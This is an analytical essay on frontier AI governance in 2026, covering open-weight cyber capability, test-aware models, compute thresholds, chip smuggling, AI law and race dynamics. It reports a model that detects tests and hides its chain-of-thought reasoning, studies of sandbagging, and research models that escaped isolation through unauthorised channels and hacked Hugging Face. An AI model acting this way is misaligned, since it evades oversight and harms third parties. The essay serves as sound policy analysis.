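Even a perfect safeguard on closed models would matter only until an open-weight model could do the same things. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months.

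AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The main open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to work through. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

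These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media, in *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that GLM-5.2 was good at spotting flaws but that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning them into working attacks.

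Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. In Z.ai's own testing, it trailed only two of the American models compared on one test of building attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, so it isn't clear that the lag has kept shrinking since AISI's measurement.

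Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January that can break into ordinary corporate networks, and its safeguards hold completely. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, one with the same skill appears between 1 May and 1 August, and attackers have to wait until then. If the company also gave the model to defenders two months before releasing it, they have six to nine months to use it before attackers get the same capability. If somebody finds a jailbreak in March, skilled attackers get in early, but the rest may still have to wait. The same delay recurs with the next model, so attackers without a jailbreak keep working with tools that are several months behind.

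AISI calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", which is useful only if defenders act during it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and Mozilla's improved techniques for steering them. Mozilla's engineers now think defenders can win "decisively", as they write in *The zero-days are numbered*.

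Most software projects don't have engineers like Mozilla's to fix their flaws. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. By 22 May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. AI may help with the fixes too. In November OpenAI said that a new restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, had worked through 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost at $1.2 million, but the news reports it draws on differ on whether all the fixes were in place or only ready.

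Users must then install the fixes quickly, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed the need for scarce experts to turn a fix into an attack. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each time. A browser can update itself overnight but a hospital may need months, so the lag is long enough for some defenders and far too short for others.

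Safeguards can also hinder defenders, which seems to be the accelerationists' best practical point. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked its work because they misclassified it as an attack. The investigators turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. Some security researchers similarly complain that the limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use unrestricted open-weight models. Staged access is meant to solve this problem, but only for those the developer has vetted. OpenAI itself argues against confining such tools to a small group of approved partners.

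Developers might be able to make the lag longer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it, so anyone who removes the refusals gets the knowledge. AISI reports early evidence that filtering can remove harmful capabilities and leave the useful ones, though it isn't clear how well this works in practice. Someone could still train an open-weight model on the missing material, but that should take more work than removing refusals. Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that writes good software has to know a lot about how software breaks.

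Open-weight developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Delay is about the only way such a company can stage access.

### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from tests, and tests are getting less reliable. In a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) describes researchers' tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. About half the time, Astra could detect that it was in a test. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez is arguing for a slowdown and summarises their work briefly, so her account probably leaves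 out some qualifications.

Earlier results from AISI were more reassuring. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to look less capable, and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The models were also from an older generation, and AISI warns that its methods could miss sandbagging if a model doesn't write about it.

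If an expert gets a forbidden answer out of a model, the safeguard has failed, whether or not the model recognised the test. Good behaviour in tests has become weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. This is a problem for the critics as well as the developers. One popular proposal would let companies keep building until a model reached a dangerous level of capability, and then make them prove that they could control it. Rodriguez likes the idea but admits that current tests aren't good enough to support it.

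### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI had been testing internally how well several of them could hack, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

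The models don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. An early account in Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test they were taking. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its models had used, it learned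 that Hugging Face had already done so.

The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its own models, but much weaker evidence about the safeguards on released models, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. If so, OpenAI had a way to detect the attack but didn't use it in the tests. But this is the company's own judgement, and detecting the attack might not have stopped it. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks when the behaviour first appeared.

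This case doesn't establish that nobody can contain a model this capable, which someone who thinks safeguards are futile might claim. The claim may turn out to be true of later models. OpenAI now plans measures including tighter network restrictions, regular automated security testing, better alerts and chain-of-thought monitoring. Most of these are ordinary security practice, and OpenAI had yet to put them fully in place, so the case can't show that they don't work.

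The incident does expose a gap in safeguards designed for customers. Staged access and account bans can't stop a model from causing harm inside the company before its release, so until then the public has to rely on the developer's own precautions. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but the *Second key update* from Australia's Department of Industry notes that companies don't always implement their frameworks fully and that outsiders have difficulty checking whether they do.

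## Can governments enforce rules on frontier AI developers?

To enforce rules on testing and securing AI models, a government needs to know who is training a model the rules cover, ideally before the training ends. It must also check what developers report and punish those who lie. Accelerationists doubt that any government can do this when people can copy a model and send it abroad in an afternoon. The usual reply is that hardware is much easier to control than software.

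### Why regulators count chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, but chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship and install. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases an approach to regulation on this difference, and its appendix compares computing power to uranium. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Officials can count chips, and a supplier can refuse to sell them to a particular customer. A few firms dominate several steps in making chips, including the lithography that prints the finest circuits.

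Counting chips also gives a rough measure of training compute, which engineers state in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. A company that rents out the chips can check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model or the data.

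Sastry and colleagues' proposals included reports by cloud companies, an international chip registry, and hardware that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed. Governments have taken up the simpler ones, while the registry and the hardware remain proposals. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later repealed, told companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Influential Chinese scholars have also proposed a threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Governments therefore use compute mainly to decide which developers to question and to keep chips from rivals, and they do very little to check how chips are used once installed.

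### What a compute threshold can catch

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the current ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, she writes, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also keep outperforming much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. This comparison probably makes her argument look stronger than it is, because a small model can train for longer and use more compute than its size suggests. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one reset each year to a percentile of that year's models, and adding an index of several risk measures.

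Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is tight. So they want regulators to use the compute threshold only as an initial filter, to choose which models to examine. Tests of those models then determine which safeguards the developer must add. Measured capability would be a better guide, but nobody can measure it before the model exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that misclassifying a model does little harm when the developer's only duty is to register. This is a good answer as long as the duty is light, but it gets weaker if a government uses the same threshold to impose a heavier one, such as getting approval before release.

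Hooker's objection gets stronger over time, because a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that needed C FLOP at the start needs C / g^t after t years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency has historically improved about 3-fold a year. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training runs had been growing about 4-fold a year. The table below follows a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run at that time. The last column shows what would happen if efficiency improved twice as fast.

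| Years later | Largest training run | Same capability, efficiency up 3× a year | Same capability, efficiency up 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed to reach the capability falls below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. The frontier stays far above the threshold because leading developers use better algorithms and more chips to build stronger models, rather than reproducing last year's for less money. A follower that only wants what the leader had two years ago can train its model below the threshold. A fixed threshold is therefore a decent way to make the first company with a new capability test it, but it does little to keep others from acquiring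 that capability later.

Some developers behind the frontier already train models with less compute than the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, treats it as a replication of OpenAI's o1 within a few months. The European Commission can still apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it decides the model is capable enough, but it has to know about the model first.

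Regulators could lower the compute threshold every year as the compute needed for a given capability falls, but they would then cover many harmless models. Even fixed thresholds cover more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes combining a 10^25 FLOP threshold with a company-size test, so that the rules would bind only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would limit how many companies the regulator has to oversee, but it would deliberately exempt small developers that follow the leaders.

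### Gains after pretraining

Legislators wrote these thresholds with pretraining in mind, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Developers now get much of their progress afterwards, by fine-tuning the model with further training and letting it use more computation on each answer (inference). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can match the effect of 5 to 20 times as much training compute, though fine-tuning usually uses only about 1% of the compute that pretraining did. If efficiency triples each year, that equals between one and a half and nearly three years of efficiency gains. They would still count only pretraining compute, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and nobody could re-measure it each time. A recital in the AI Act instead counts all the compute used to improve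 a model before its release.

A developer may also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. A more awkward problem, raised in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), is that somebody could take a model from below the threshold and get the performance of one above it by giving it far more computation per question. This has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much. But if the threshold included inference, the same model could fall on either side of it depending on what each customer did with it.

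Heim and Koessler now look too optimistic in expecting any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual, because OpenAI released o1, which relies heavily on inference, a few months after their paper appeared. Caputo suggests that cloud companies could report any customer who uses more computation to run a model than its developer used to train it. He admits this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what the customer was doing. It might also fail if dangerous uses do not need unusual amounts of computation.

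Caputo also worried that if pretraining stopped producing gains, many more companies might reach the frontier, overwhelming regulators used to watching a few. That hasn't happened at the very front, where OpenAI and Anthropic were still among the leaders in late 2026. Heavy inference also needs a lot of chips, so the companies that do most of it remain fairly easy to find.

### Chips that reached China anyway

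Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the hardest test compute governance has faced, and smugglers have clearly beaten them many times. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since November 2025, in which eleven people were charged over roughly $974 million in chips and servers. Prosecutors say that in each case a front company bought the hardware, false paperwork named a buyer who never used it, and a middleman in Southeast Asia sent it on to China. One front company, in Texas, allegedly shipped chips labeled "adapter modules".

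The largest case involves a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that he and a colleague had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the accused also staged dummy servers in the company's boxes for an audit when the real ones were already on their way. If that is true, it weakens the case for relying on inspections, because an inspector who counts boxes can miss the diversion of servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

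*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports two guilty pleas, and *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts one more prosecution. Most of the claims in these cases are still allegations.

The $974 million in hardware known to have been smuggled could plausibly have supplied a serious training run. That total is rough because it adds payments in one case to the value of servers in others. Scher and colleagues price 16 Nvidia H100s, a more recent chip, at about $500,000, so the money would buy about 31,000 of them. If one developer ran them all together at half their rated speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 75 days. The real chips seem to have gone to various buyers, and some of the money paid for the rest of the server, but investigators have presumably missed some shipments.

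Nvidia disputes that smuggled chips are much use. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes its spokesman as saying that data centres are too large and complex for smuggling to be practical, and that the company won't support or repair restricted products. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but scattered purchases through middlemen probably are slower and more expensive than an ordinary order.

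The overall effect of the controls is much harder to determine. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company is around six months behind the United States. That gap alone doesn't show the effect of the controls, because we don't know how far behind China would have been if it could buy freely. The prosecutions don't settle the question either, because a rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better policing.

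The American government has also been inconsistent about its own chip export controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, its case against smugglers of Nvidia chips, on the same day. By December 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its position, saying that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for some American-headquartered companies. Part of the controls' weakness therefore comes from policy choices, and that part doesn't show that the controls are unenforceable.

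Accelerationists can fairly claim that hardware gets smuggled across borders. But regulating a frontier developer at home is easier than keeping hardware out of a foreign country that badly wants it. The developer has an address, employees, investors and customers, and it rents or owns data centres that officials can locate. OpenAI can't escape enforcement by shutting down and quickly starting again under a new name, as a smuggler can with a shell company.

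### What the laws now allow

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

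The office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. In one, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate a model itself. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

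American states have narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

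For a serious breach, a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would risk a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe, but only $1 million per violation in California. A million-dollar fine is unlikely to change a decision about a frontier model, although a public lawsuit might. Anthropic wants American governments to have stronger powers, including the power to block a dangerous release and to impose penalties that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

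As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have fined any frontier developer under the AI Act, and California does not seem to have fined anyone under SB 53. Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate and hear a company's response. But Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI as saying the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. Soares also reports that Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. The Commission knows where to find the developers it regulates, but it is uncertain whether it is willing to punish an American one.

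### A treaty with inspectors

Some critics want much more than national laws. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than people at every cognitive task, until it can be built safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. They concede that neither government is currently willing to sign it.

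The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers to look for existing chips. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, other measures to disrupt their work.

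The limit of 16 chips works by making an illegal training run very slow. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer could try to get around the limit by spreading the training over many sites. A hundred such clusters in separate buildings would cost about $50 million and could in theory finish in 15 days, though slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips networked to work together as a single cluster, but it might be hard to detect. Caputo thinks advances in distributed computing will make compute governance less effective than it is today.

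Libertarian critics see all this as a threat to freedom. A November 2026 essay on dossier.today describes the proposal as "complete tyranny" over AI because it would gather chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict research. It calls for open-weight models to spread the technology so widely that no company or committee can control it. The essay exaggerates in places, since the proposal exempts small clusters and permits continued use of existing AI. But the worry is reasonable, and people who favour compute governance share some of it. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from the rules entirely.

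Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, possibly between one and ten people, would have unrivalled power. This may convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't will think the agreement requires a lot of surveillance to guard against an imaginary threat.

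The better reply to the civil-liberties objection is that very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. A government can therefore inspect a handful of companies and some large data centres without looking at anybody's laptop, much as it inspects nuclear plants without searching homes. This mostly answers the objection for rules on hardware.

The draft doesn't answer the enforcement objection for research. It would forbid work on more efficient training methods and allow monitored runs to use only techniques from an approved list. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers and encourage colleagues to inform on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but officials would closely watch what those people think about and publish. Caputo considers the drawbacks of controls on ideas too great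 in general, and the controls themselves open to extreme abuse and unlikely to work for long. The failure of American encryption controls in the 1990s supports this view.

### When ordinary computers become enough

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions regrettable, but include them because more efficient training could reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. The promise to leave ordinary users alone holds only while that requirement exceeds the computing power they have. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how much efficiency would have to improve for someone to train it in one year on unmonitored hardware, again at half the rated speed.

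| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Efficiency gain needed | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.5 × 10^23 | 400-fold | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| One H100 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6,400-fold | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| A home computer a tenth as fast as an H100 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 64,000-fold | 10.1 | 6.2 |

The reply therefore starts to fail at about a 400-fold gain, when a small company could do in its office what now takes a large data centre. It fails completely at around 64,000-fold, because a government would have to monitor home computers to enforce the same limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway. If the dangerous capability needed 10^27 FLOP instead, each date would be about two years later at the slower rate and a little over one year later at the faster.

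These dates are uncertain. Cheaper chips would bring them forward wherever no limit on cluster size applied. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, which would let somebody with $500,000 reach the first row in a little over four years at the slower rate. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and the next such idea may come without warning. But the dates could also be later, because nobody knows whether efficiency can keep improving at 3 times a year for a decade.

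The arrangement would end much sooner if a model were published or stolen. Running a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so inspectors looking for large training runs would not detect its use. Scher and colleagues say that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. Without limits on research, data-centre inspections would probably work for some years, and only for models whose weights had not been published or stolen.

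## Does slowing down at home hand the lead to rivals?

A rule that a government enforces on every company in its jurisdiction may still not make the world safer, because the restricted work may move to someone the rule doesn't bind. This displacement argument probably persuades more people outside the accelerationist movement than any other argument in the debate.

Suppose Anthropic holds a model back for six months because it doubts the safeguards. Customers who want the best coding tool go to a rival, and so do researchers who want to work on the strongest models and investors who want growth. Anthropic then earns less and buys fewer chips, so its next model is weaker, and other companies have less reason to copy its safety practices. The same reasoning applies to countries. If the United States makes its companies wait, Chinese companies win the customers, and the Chinese government may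 get the strongest systems first. In either case, someone else builds the AI on much the same schedule and may be less careful. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks said of China in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

Anthropic has justified its existence in much the same way. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Accelerationists and the company they most often accuse of fear-mongering therefore share the premise that if one developer holds back, others will build powerful AI anyway. They disagree about how much anyone can slow down before rivals take the lead.

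### Two models of the race

Two simple games illustrate much of the disagreement. In each, two rivals choose to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's. The numbers are invented.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets you 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So racing is better for you whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. You both race and get 2 each, although you would each get 3 if you both slowed.

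The second is an assurance game:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here you gain more if both sides finish carefully than if you win a reckless race. Slowing is your better choice if the rival slows, and racing is better if the rival races. If you think the rival will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 1 + 3q on average and racing is worth 2 + q, so slowing is better when q is above one half. Two selfish rivals can therefore both slow down if they trust each other enough.

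The dispute is largely about which table describes AI, which depends on how much a rival's accident would harm everyone. As in Grace's toy model, a large enough shared loss turns an arms race into an assurance game. Suppose that any racing, by one side or both, lowers each side's payoff by L on average. Racing alone in the first table is then worth 4 − L, while slowing together is still worth 3, so the game becomes an assurance game when L exceeds 1. But slowing alone never helps, because a rival that races exposes you to the same accident whether or not you race, so you might as well race too.

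An accident that harmed only the side that caused it would have a different effect. Once the expected harm was above 1, each side would hold back for its own sake, whatever its rival did, and nobody would need a treaty. Shared harm makes an agreement more valuable and unilateral restraint less so. (This assumes that a second racer adds no danger of its own. If joining in costs you more than one extra point of expected harm, slowing is better even when the rival races.)

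Rivals choose whether to race repeatedly, which can make it easier for both to slow down. Suppose two sides play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each would race forever after the other cheated once. Each side gets 3 a year if both slow down, while a side that cheats gets 4 that year and 2 every year after. Neither side gains by cheating if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This works only if each side can detect cheating quickly and no single year's winner can end the game. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, may doubt the second condition. That expectation makes cheating more tempting, even though it also makes an agreement seem most urgent.

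### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

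Some signatories added comments that seem to describe one game or the other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is true in both games once a player expects the other to race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge helps in an assurance game, where each side needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

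Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such harm would reach people in every country, whoever had built the agents, so if Amodei is right, the assurance game is the better model.

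He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He didn't want companies to halt training, and he thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

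Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from models inside a company.

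Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). If only winning matters, losses shared by both sides don't count against racing, and racing is the right choice.

Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they thought they should. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* gives more of his reasoning. He pointed out that the companies could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face incident, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

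If Sacks is right about customers, a company that slows down to make its models dependable may keep its business, so rivals would displace it less than the argument suggests. His advice is harder to reconcile with his warning about China. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier. If so, a long voluntary slowdown would use up as much of America's lead as a compulsory one. His positions are consistent if he means a short voluntary slowdown and a long compulsory pause. In that case, he and Amodei disagree less about slowing down than about who should decide. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that Sacks thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", so he probably also thinks the shared loss is small.

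"Go ahead" also leaves out the companies just behind the leaders. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, Google could soon take the lead. The two companies could ask Google to join them, but Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He was presumably referring to competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they make.

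Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that incentives cause the race and that regulation can change those incentives. In the tables, a fine would lower the payoff to racing. If it lowered that payoff by more than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, slowing would be a company's best choice whatever its rivals did.

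On 30 November Amodei asked for a law of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
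3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody may use a much more capable model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safety measures have improved to match.

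Parekh (2026) says in his newsletter post *AI* that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Amodei wants the law to bind only frontier companies and to be compulsory, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Such a law would largely deal with displacement between American companies, since none of them could gain by ignoring it, but displacement to China would remain.

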